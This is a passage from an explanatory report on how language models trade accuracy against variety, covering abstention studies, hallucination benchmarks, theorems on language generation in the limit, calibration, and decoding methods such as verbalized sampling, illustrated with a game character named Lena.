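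A model's error rate alone doesn't determine how much its answers vary. On algebra, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on math were both right about 49% of the time, but the embedding distance among correct answers was 0.055 for Think and 0.119 for RL-Zero.

The second comparison uses the RL-Zero version trained with rewards for following instructions. On IFEval, it followed the format 60% of the time, up from 45% for the base model, and its variation among correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. The improvement was narrow, however. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, its answers beat the base model's only 33% of the time.

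Variation among correct answers is also useful for voting, which means taking the most common of several answers. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. The comparison is fairer between the two models with equal accuracy on algebra, where voting raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

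### Fewer errors by declining to answer

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, as Lena does when she says "I don't remember". Researchers call this abstention, and the player learns less as a result.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why one score can't capture this. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and less than 5% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. Zhang and colleagues compare how well two models choose when to decline by making both answer the same share of questions.

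They also break the error rate into parts. If c is the share of questions answered and r₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything, then:

Error rate among answers = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

D is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. A is the net number of wrong answers that retraining turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers given.

Suppose the model playing Lena would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. It declines 30, and 24 of those would have been wrong, so D is 0.8. Without retraining, A is 0 and the error rate among its answers falls from 40% to 23%. If the model declined 30 questions at random, D would be 0.4 and the error rate would stay at 40%. But the player would hear 28 false answers instead of 40, so a count of errors would show an improvement even though the model had learned nothing about when to decline.

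### What declining costs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Whenever a model declined to answer, they asked it again and made it guess. The correct guesses show roughly how many right answers it had withheld.

Their own prompt asks the model for its confidence and tells it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and declining to answer 0.4. It also lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results, with the first three columns given per 100 questions.

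| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45 | 52 | 3 | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 22% | 47% |
| Zong and colleagues' prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 | 36% | 81% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 32% | 82% |

The simple instruction removed nearly nine-tenths of the wrong answers but also half of the right ones. The payoff prompt kept far more right answers but let through three times as many errors. Hiding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the payoff prompt for this model, but worse for the other two that Zong and colleagues tested.

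GPT-5 mini didn't follow the announced scoring rule exactly. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model that estimated its chances accurately and followed the rule would have had an error rate below 30%.

The best method depends on how serious a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the confidence cutoff scores 20 per 100 questions, the simple instruction 16 and the ordinary prompt −6. If a wrong answer loses three points, only the simple instruction scores above zero. That much caution might be justified for clues, because a false one can send the player after the wrong suspect, but it would not be justified for details like the weather.

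The same instruction can also affect models very differently. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and kept 84% of its right answers, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

### When a test rewards silence

The mix of questions in a test can make declining seem to have almost no downside. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports that instructing GPT-4o-mini to decline when it lacked enough evidence cut its hallucination rate from 38% to 0%, and that the model declined only one of the ten answerable questions. But 40 of the 50 questions called for declining, so a system that declined every question would have scored 80%.

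That is the same score GPT-4o-mini achieved with a second method, a filter that blocked answers when repeated attempts disagreed or had little support in the supplied text. The filter let every answerable question through. But when two sources contradicted each other, the model usually picked one and repeated it, so the filter missed 70% of those errors. The same problem would arise if a suspect's case file contained two conflicting times.

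The hallucination rate also depends on how it is calculated. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't right, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57%.

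Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. A model that small is unlikely to know most of the answers, so it probably ranks well because it so often declines to answer. A designer who chose Lena's model by this rate alone could end up with a suspect who hardly ever tells the player anything.

### Choosing better when to decline

Better selection of which questions to answer can reduce errors without reducing the number of answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector on 8,000 examples written by Qwen3-14B to recognize right answers. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, using the selector instead of the model's own confidence score raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that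 is about 11 more right answers and no more wrong ones.

The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It again beat the model's own confidence score, but with mistakes penalized, it scored lower than declining every question would have.

Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to decline questions gave it little advantage in choosing which ones to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions that such a model declined were ones it had originally got wrong, compared with 84.6% for an untrained model with a good confidence measure. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers. They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence cutoff afterwards. When both approaches answered the same share of questions, the average error rate was 26.0% with the cutoff and 26.9% for the model trained to decline.

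Semantic entropy, one of the confidence measures that Zhang and colleagues used, depends on variation. To compute it, researchers sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning. Answers with many different meanings suggest that the model can't answer the question reliably. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained for accuracy, semantic entropy often became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish why, but a loss of variation could be one cause, since a wrong answer repeated every time gets the same score as a right answer repeated every time.

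## Is the trade-off mathematically unavoidable?

The trade-off is unavoidable only if a model must be able to produce everything valid. For most collections of possible languages, no system that learns from valid examples alone can cover the whole language and also stop making errors. However, a system can always cover half of the language, by one measure, and still do so. A separate theorem shows that a model whose probabilities match those of real text must invent some facts. None of these theorems deals with relevance or with how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

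### Learning a language from examples

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat text generation as a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences Lena could say without contradicting her case file.

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
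2. The adversary secretly chooses one of the languages.
3. In each round, the adversary shows the learner one string from that language. The order is up to the adversary, but every string has to appear eventually.
4. The learner outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown. Nobody tells the learner whether the string is valid.

The learner generates in the limit if, after some round, all of its outputs are valid.

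In an older version of the game, which Gold introduced in 1967, the learner had to name the language. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible for every countable list.

One of their examples shows why generating is easier. Suppose every candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced integers, some with a starting point and others endless in both directions. After a learner is given 5 and 8, the spacing could still be 1 or 3, and the sequence may or may not continue below 5. But every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14 and 17, so the learner can safely output those.

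For other lists, the learner needs a more general method. It keeps the candidate languages that fit the examples so far, then selects each one that lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits. The selected languages form a chain in which each contains the next. The correct language eventually joins this chain permanently, so a learner that always draws from the smallest language it has found in the chain eventually stops making errors.

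The drawback is that the chain can keep shrinking, leaving the learner with an ever smaller part of the correct language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early errors to hallucination and the later narrowing to mode collapse, but left open whether the narrowing was necessary.

### All the numbers, or all but one

Later papers let the learner output a whole set of strings in each round, representing everything it could generate. The learner is consistent if this set eventually contains nothing invalid. It has exact breadth if the set eventually contains every valid string that the adversary hasn't yet shown.

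Suppose the language is either all the natural numbers or all of them except one. The adversary has shown every number up to 100 except 3. Either 3 is not in the language or the adversary has not shown it yet, so the learner risks including an invalid number or leaving out a valid one.

A simple strategy is to withhold the smallest number that hasn't appeared:

| Numbers shown | Number withheld | If 3 is missing from the language | If no number is missing |
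|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 is still a possible error | 1 is left out |
| 5, 1 | 2 | 3 is still a possible error | 2 is left out |
| 5, 1, 2 | 3 | The set is exactly right | 3 is left out |
| 5, 1, 2, 4 | 3 | The set is exactly right | 3 is left out |
| 5, 1, 2, 4, 3 | 6 | (No longer possible) | 6 is left out |

If a number is missing, all the smaller ones eventually appear, and from then on the learner withholds the missing number. If no number is missing, the learner never makes an error. It withholds one valid number at a time, but it doesn't withhold any number forever.

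No learner can achieve exact breadth in both cases. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove this for the integers, and the same argument works here. The adversary lists the numbers but skips 1. Because 1 might be missing, the learner must eventually leave out 1 and nothing else. Once it does, the adversary shows 1 and skips a later number until the learner leaves that one out. If the adversary keeps doing this, every number eventually appears, so none was missing, but the learner has left out a valid number infinitely many times.

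The learner can instead risk an error. Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that a learner could ignore the examples and list all the numbers in order, which would cover the whole language with at most one error.

The loss is much greater in another of their examples, where the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward. If the lowest number so far is −5, including everything below it may add infinitely many invalid numbers, while excluding those numbers may leave out infinitely many valid ones. The adversary can list numbers from 0 upward until the learner excludes all but finitely many of the negative numbers, then show −1 and repeat the process from there. The learner then keeps leaving out infinitely many valid numbers, however long the game lasts.

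### When full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version of this result for examples drawn at random. Every valid string has some chance of being drawn. Consistency now means that the chance of the model being able to produce anything invalid falls to zero as the number of examples grows. Breadth means that the chance of it being able to produce every unseen valid string rises to one. No training algorithm can achieve both under these conditions:

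- The list of candidates is not identifiable, meaning that no learner can always work out the correct language from valid examples alone.
- For any string, a program can decide whether the trained model could produce it.

Most interesting lists meet the first condition. Angluin showed in 1980 that a list is identifiable only if every candidate has a finite set of telltale strings that are not all in any smaller candidate inside it. The set of all natural numbers has no telltale strings if the list also includes every set that leaves out just one number, because any finite set of numbers fits inside one of those smaller sets. The collection of regular languages, which are sets of strings that a very simple kind of program can recognize, also fails Angluin's test.

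Models that write one token at a time meet the second condition, because a program can check whether the model could have chosen each token in a string.

The proof works by contradiction. Valid examples can't rule out a candidate that is too large, since they also fit the larger language. But if a model were both consistent and broad, any string it couldn't produce would be invalid. A learner could therefore use the model to label strings as valid or invalid, and discard each candidate that conflicted with the labels. Eventually the learner would identify the language, which the first condition rules out.

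Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) removed the second condition in a follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. They proved that exact breadth is possible if and only if the list is identifiable, whatever kind of generator is used. They also studied approximate breadth, which lets the learner leave out finitely many valid strings. Approximate breadth is possible when at most one number is missing, but still impossible for the regular languages.

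Approximate breadth becomes as hard as exact breadth if the learner's set also has to stop changing. This requirement, called "stability" in the theoretical papers, is unrelated to steady scores. The withholding strategy doesn't meet the requirement, because the withheld number keeps rising when no number is missing.

Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. A learner that is told "3 is not in the language" knows which number is missing. More generally, if every string eventually appears labelled valid or invalid, each wrong candidate eventually conflicts with a label. The learner can then settle on the correct language and produce everything in it.

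Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback, which teaches a model what not to write. But their result shows only that labels make full breadth possible. Real feedback covers a tiny share of possible answers, and post-training doesn't follow the method in the proof. So their result doesn't conflict with the finding that post-training removed most of the variation in Olmo 3.

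### Half of the language is always possible

Under exact breadth, a learner fails whether it leaves out one valid string or almost all of them. Density is a finer measure. With the valid strings listed in a fixed order, density is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n strings that the learner outputs at some point in the game. If the share has no limit, the usual measure is the lowest value it keeps coming close to.

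*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) proves that for every countable list of languages, a learner can reach a density of 1/2 and still stop making errors. Their earlier method guaranteed only 1/8. No method can guarantee more than 1/2, even if the learner knows the language from the start, because the learner and the adversary take turns, and the learner can't use the roughly half of the strings that the adversary can show first. By this measure, avoiding errors doesn't reduce how much of the language the learner can guarantee to cover.

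This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because density counts everything the learner outputs over the whole game, whereas exact breadth concerns what it could output in a single round. In the example with a possible starting point, a learner that has seen nothing below −5 can wait before outputting lower numbers. If the adversary later shows −10, all the numbers between −10 and −5 become safe to output.

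Even if the adversary only ever shows part of the language, with density α, the learner can still reach a density of α/2.

### Gaps that an average hides

A learner's output can have a high overall density and still have large gaps. Suppose a learner outputs every natural number except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. It misses only 210 of the first million numbers, and its output has density 1. But the gaps keep getting longer, with 11 consecutive numbers missing starting at 1,024 and 21 starting at 1,048,576.

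A gap like this in text could be a topic or a style. Lena could cover half of everything she might validly say and still say almost nothing about her sister. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measured the lowest density in any long stretch of strings (the lower Banach density). They proved that for some countable lists, every learner that stops making errors must leave longer and longer stretches almost empty.

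They also proved that simpler lists don't have this problem. The test for whether a list is simple enough removes every language that has a set of telltale strings, then repeats the process with the languages that remain. If nothing is left after a finite number of rounds, the learner can cover half of every long stretch. Both number examples pass, because the first round removes everything except the full set of numbers and the second round removes that.

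This table shows what a learner can achieve if it also has to stop making errors:

| Measure of breadth | All natural numbers, or all but one | All integers, or all from a starting point upward | Every countable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unseen valid string | No | No | No |
| All but finitely many of them | Yes | No | No |
| Half of the strings overall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half of every long stretch | Yes | Yes | No |

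In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) found the best possible local density for any language when the strings lie along a line. It can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the language, and a single learner can achieve it for every candidate language on the list.

That is not always true if the strings have two or more coordinates, such as topic and tone. In one example, some learner can guarantee a density of 1/4 for one special language, and another can guarantee 1/2 for all the others. But any single learner's two guarantees add up to at most 1/2, so a learner that guarantees 1/4 for the special language can guarantee at most 1/4 for the others. All of these learners eventually stop making errors, so the trade-off is between possible languages rather than between breadth and error.

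### Does allowing errors increase breadth?

If breadth and accuracy trade off, a learner that is allowed to keep making some errors should be able to cover more. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) found a case where it can. They rank the strings by preference and give each one a deadline. For example, the string ranked i might have to appear by round i², so the tenth string would be due by round 100.

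For some lists, the adversary can then force any learner that stops making errors to a density of 0, whatever the deadlines are. The adversary shows only strings from a small language for a very long time, and the learner has to output only strings from that language in case it is the correct one. By the time the adversary shows anything else, the learner has missed nearly all of the deadlines up to some point in the ranking. The adversary can repeat this with larger and larger languages.

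A learner that keeps making errors, but ever more rarely, can reach 1/2 again. This works for any deadlines that grow faster than linearly with rank. With the i² deadlines, the error rate after t rounds can approach zero at any rate slower than 1/√t.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found the opposite in a game without deadlines. They define the hallucination rate as the long-run share of rounds in which the learner's output is wrong. For countable collections, a learner can already reach a density of 1/2 and eventually stop making errors, so these results concern uncountable collections. For one such collection, a learner can eventually stop making errors, but its density is 0, and allowing more errors, even without limit, does not raise it.

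Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that the two limits can be independent. For any density up to 1/2 and any hallucination rate above zero, they constructed a collection in which a learner can achieve exactly those values and can't improve on either. For example, in one collection a learner that is wrong 10% of the time can cover 30% of the language. It couldn't reduce its errors even by giving up all of that coverage, or increase its coverage by making more errors.

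These collections were constructed for the proofs, and the theorems don't show how common such collections are. But the theorems do show that breadth and accuracy can both be limited without a trade-off between them.

### Why calibrated models must invent facts

Most of these theorems concern whether a learner can eventually avoid all errors. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so they could in principle produce any false sentence. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the important question is then how often they produce false sentences.

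The theorem concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that had a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average.

Suppose 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other document. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, then implies that about 20% of new documents would contain a fact missing from the training data. To match real text, a calibrated model has to devote about 20% of its output to statements that weren't in its training data. If the facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, the model has no basis for separating true unseen statements from false ones. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber the true statements, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

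With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

Hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents. M measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and F/H is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. With a million documents, S = 0.20, M = 0 and a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, the hallucination rate is at least 19.3%. If M rises to 0.15, the minimum falls to 4.3%.

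For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the training documents are independent, contain no falsehoods and have at most one relevant fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true on average, with none far more likely than the rest.

The theorem doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in training, or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, such as Lena's case file, because software could check answers against the document and filter out mistakes.

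Kalai and Vempala don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can give up some calibration. GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after post-training, which they say fits their prediction that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

A model can give up calibration and still produce varied output. A model that chose evenly among a million memorized facts would be highly varied and never wrong. It would be badly calibrated, because it would never state a fact missing from its training data. The theorem therefore ties errors to matching real text and does not cover how varied the output is.

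### Relevance, prompts and repeated answers

In all of these theorems, a string is either valid or invalid. "I keep books for a living" is valid for Lena whatever the player asks, so a learner could succeed without ever answering a question.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts. In each round, the adversary supplies the start of a string and the learner has to complete it validly. Kalavasis and colleagues say most of their results carry over to this version. But the extension doesn't compare loose prompts with tight ones, so it can't show whether detailed rules would make a suspect less varied.

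Results "in the limit" also set no limit on how long the errors can continue, so a learner could be wrong for a billion rounds and still succeed. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when examples are drawn at random, the chance of error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows, but how soon this helps depends on the unknown distribution. Kleinberg and Wei say they do not intend their methods as efficient procedures for finite samples.

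Breadth also differs from variation among answers to one question. Suppose that 99.9% of the time, Lena's model outputs that she was playing cards, and it spreads the remaining 0.1% of its probability over every other valid answer. It has exact breadth, but 16 samples would all be the same about 98% of the time. Another model might choose evenly among 1,000 valid answers and give no others. Two of its answers would differ 99.9% of the time, but its set of possible answers would have zero density in an infinite language.

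## Can one dimension be improved without losing on the others?

Yes, one dimension can be improved on some tasks without losing on the others. Asking a model for several answers at once increased variation in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times, with little loss of quality on average. Choosing the most likely word only where a mistake would be serious gave more varied math solutions at the same accuracy. No one has shown that these methods give a game character more varied lines without adding contradictions. Testing whether tight prompts affect some roles more than others would probably take more than 80 game characters in each role.

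### Why more samples add little variety

Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is calibration, meaning how a model divides its probability between valid and invalid answers. They define validity as the total probability of all valid answers. Diversity is the effective number of valid answers the model uses, divided by the number that exist:

Diversity = e^H / |V|

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the valid answers, and |V| is the number of valid answers. A model that named only five US states, all equally often, would score 5/50, or 0.1.

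Drawing more samples doesn't change these probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among 99 others. On average, 160 samples contain about 16 different answers. A model that chose evenly among all 100 answers would produce about 15 in only 16 samples. The average distance between two answers doesn't rise with more samples. Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't plot variety against the number of samples, but the probabilities they measured explain why the gain is small.

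Raising the temperature changes the probabilities, but it also makes invalid answers more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on diversity for an idealized model that ranks all valid words above invalid ones and gives each word a fixed fraction of the probability of the word ranked just above it. Suppose an answer has ten points where exactly two words are valid. If 95% of the answers must be valid, their theorem limits diversity to about 11%. As the requirement approaches 100%, the limit approaches 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but tests with random numbers also showed a worse trade-off for longer sequences.

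For open-ended requests such as stories and jokes, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested cutoffs on sequences of up to three tokens. Even the best cutoffs had to drop some valid tokens to exclude invalid ones, and the problem grew with each additional token. Larger models did only slightly better. They therefore recommend giving the software some other evidence of which tokens are valid.

### Asking for several answers at once

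In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that post-training makes a model give the most typical response to a request. On this account, asking for a list adds variety because a typical list of five contains different jokes, whereas the most typical single joke is the same every time.

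They trace the problem to people's preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, then training changes the probabilities of equally good answers as follows:

New probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

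If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5. Among the valid words for Lena's card game, "cards" would rise from 63% to 83%.

The main test collected 30 answers to each prompt. The two list methods produced five answers per request. The table gives averages over the models tested, with embedding distance multiplied by 100 and quality scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

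| Task and score | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variation | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, variation | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, variation | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

A plain list accounted for 59% to 89% of the gain. Asking for probabilities added the rest, with almost no further loss of quality. But individual models differed from the averages. The quality of GPT-4.1-mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems improved from 60.6 to 69.7, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself.

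Human raters also found the lists with probabilities more varied. For stories, the average rating on a four-point scale was 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, plain lists did nearly as well as lists with probabilities, at 2.93 compared with 3.01.

Questions with many right answers give a clearer measure of error. In *Verbalized Sampling*, 40 questions like "Name a US state" were each put to the model in three ways. 100 answers requested one at a time covered 10% of the possible right answers, a plain list covered 64%, and verbalized sampling covered 67%. Almost all the single answers were correct, compared with 96% of the answers in either kind of list. On 300 factual questions with one right answer, accuracy hardly changed, from 31% for single answers to 33% for the first choice in verbalized sampling.

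The benefit of requesting probabilities is less certain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with just asking for all possible answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had given 93% of the correct answers without probabilities and 87% with them, while Llama 8B did slightly better with them. Both results suggest that most of the benefit comes from requesting many answers together.

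In the test closest to a game, models played people whom a charity worker asked for a donation. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the software picked one. This moved the distribution of donations closer to that of real people, reducing the difference between the two from 0.39 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average gap between each simulated donation and the matching real one hardly changed. The conversations became more varied, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the characters contradicted their descriptions.

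For Lena, the software could request five replies, discard any that contradicted the case file and pick one of the rest at random. It would still need a reliable way to detect contradictions, and writing five replies would take longer than writing one.

### Varying some words but not others

Adaptive decoding changes how the software picks each word. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) measure the risk of random choice at each point in an answer:

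Risk = accuracy after the likeliest token − average accuracy after a sampled token

In one math problem, the model had to state the price of a pair of cleats. Its first choice, 20, led to the right final answer, but 30 led to a wrong one. Random sampling is therefore risky at that point, though it may be harmless elsewhere in the solution.

To find such points, Troshin and colleagues took correct solutions, replaced individual tokens with likely alternatives and let the model finish each version. They then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activity. During generation, the method picks the most likely token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at the chosen temperature elsewhere.

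They tested this on three sets of math problems with Llama 3.1 8B, counting variation only among correct solutions. The method gave a better trade-off than min-p sampling on all three sets. The difference was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher ones. But they measured variation by distinct n-grams, so the extra variation may have been in the wording rather than in how the problems were solved.

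This approach addresses the problem of using one temperature for every word. For Lena, the classifier could keep the street the same and let the card game vary. Training it would require labeling many of her answers as valid or invalid, which is harder than checking a math solution.

*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) gives a general formula for using evidence of validity:

New probability ∝ (p × e^(ηV))^(1/T)

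V is the estimated value of choosing a word, and η controls how much that estimate matters. In Lena's example, suppose V is 1 for the three valid games and 0 for "tennis", with η = 3. At T = 2, the chance that two samples differ is 0.65, up from 0.57 with ordinary sampling at T = 1, and the error rate is 3%, down from 5%. If the model's probabilities already track correctness, the formula reduces to ordinary temperature sampling. The gain here therefore comes from the added information about which words are valid.

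### Keeping variety through training

Developers can also try to keep post-training from reducing variety. Reinforcement learning depends on variety because the model learns by comparing the rewards for different attempts. If the attempts are all alike, the model learns little.

*PRISM* (2026) therefore trains a model to produce several kinds of correct answer, with a control that steers it between them, and then applies reinforcement learning. In math and coding, this preserved variety that disappeared when reinforcement learning followed standard fine-tuning. Software can check answers to math and coding tasks but can't check a suspect's dialogue in the same way, so the method may be harder to apply to Lena.

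Some of the variety lost in post-training can be recovered without retraining. Verbalized sampling recovered about 67% of a base model's diversity in creative writing. The layer experiment by Banerjee and colleagues also raised creativity scores by changing only how the software chose words.

### More variety inside a required format

Software that enforces a format follows a map of all the valid ways to continue the text. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that counts how often earlier answers used each path through this map. The method then makes tokens on rarely used paths more likely and penalizes loops.

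They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, drawing 1,000 samples for each of four formats. One format was a JSON record with a name, gender and age. Another allowed any text without the word "bomb". Only this one was suitable for measuring how natural the writing was, which they did by computing its perplexity under a second model (lower is more natural).

| Setting | Vendi score, JSON | Perplexity, free text |
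|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 14.7 | 54.6 |
| T = 1, with steering | 56.3 | 138.0 |
| T = 1.5 | 65.4 | 55,133 |
| T = 1.5, with steering | 121.8 | 81,711 |

Steering nearly quadrupled the variation in the JSON records but made free text much less natural. Luan and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature alone is not enough. For the JSON records, however, a temperature of 1.5 gave a higher Vendi score than steering at the normal temperature. Steering had a clearer advantage in exploring different structures. For email addresses, it increased the samples' coverage of the map's states from 19% to 95%, while a temperature of 1.5 increased it only to 23%. Steered generation ran at about 89% of the usual speed on average, and at 77% for JSON.

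The method suits software testing, where strange but valid inputs can expose faults. Its samples ran 59% of the branches in an email-checking program, compared with 46% for ordinary samples. It is less suitable for dialogue, because a rarely used path may produce odd characters rather than a new alibi. It also acts on the enforcement step, whereas Parikh found that most of the narrowing came from requesting JSON. Luan and colleagues compared two enforced conditions, so their results don't show whether steering restores the variation that the request removes.

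### Can variety reduce errors?

Variety can also make a model more reliable. Two studies show this, but they define "diversity" differently, and neither definition refers to a wider range of good answers for a player.

In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) mean differences inside the model. Their system processes a question through several parallel streams and combines them into one answer. Each stream uses the same base model with its own small set of trained adjustments, and training penalizes streams for being too similar. If P streams have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error is:

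σ² × ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ)

With four streams, the variance falls to a quarter if the errors are uncorrelated, to 62.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and not at all if they are identical.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the score on a test of hallucination in summaries rose from about 0.400 to 0.502. The paper describes this as a 25.6% reduction in hallucinations, but 25.6% is the increase in the score. If the score is the share of correct responses, errors fell from 60% to 50%, a reduction of about 17%. The 0.502 score also comes from using four streams, the best number for that task; with two streams, the score was 0.481.

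The method didn't help the model recall facts. On three of the four knowledge tests, a single stream did best. This fits the theory, since combining streams can cancel unrelated errors but can't supply a fact missing from all of them.

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) want wrong answers to vary so that semantic entropy can detect them. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations, so there was no disagreement to measure.

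Li and colleagues trained models on several wordings of each correct answer, using another model to check that the meaning stayed the same. In a second method, they trained models to prefer a list of differently worded answers to a list of near copies. Although the examples varied only in wording, training made the meanings of the models' answers diverge more when the models were wrong than when they were right.

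With the detector set to accept 80% of right answers, it missed 19.0% of the errors on NQ-Open after the first kind of training, down from 33.7%, and 22.4% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, down from 30.3%. Although this training improved detection, it lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%. The second method left accuracy at 69.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more than the first method did, to 55.5%.

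The detector also has trouble with questions that have several right answers, because varied answers help detect errors only when the right answers should agree. Li and colleagues found that on NQ-Open it could mistake valid differences between answers for uncertainty. It might flag Lena for naming rummy in one answer and whist in another, although both fit her case file.

### An experiment to test the role claim

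None of these methods shows whether tight prompts affect quest-givers and suspects differently. The numerical settings that Figueiredo and Elumeze propose for each role also remain untested. An experiment could test the underlying claim as follows:

1. Write many quest-givers and many suspects, each with a loose, a medium and a tight prompt. All three prompts contain the same facts, so that tighter prompts add rules but no information. Use several layouts, keeping the same one for all of a character's prompts.
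2. Ask each character five questions and collect 16 answers to each question under each prompt. Keep the model, temperature and reply format the same.
3. Have human raters score relevance and mark contradictions without knowing which prompt produced an answer. They need the character's script so that they can accept its planned lies.
4. Measure variation using the same number of valid answers from each prompt, for example eight per question. Ask other raters how different the answers in each set are.
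5. Report the average and spread of every score for each role. Separate the spread among repeated answers to one question from the differences between questions and characters.

The quantity to test is the interaction (the suspects' change minus the quest-givers'), because tight prompts might make every character equally repetitive.

Researchers still need each role's average to interpret the interaction. If the tight prompt lowers suspects' scores by 0.6 points and quest-givers' by 0.2, the interaction is −0.4, but both roles have become worse. To test whether quest-givers' answers vary less, researchers should also calculate the interaction for the spread among repeated answers. The medium prompt would show whether some structure helps before more of it does harm.

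### How many characters would it need?

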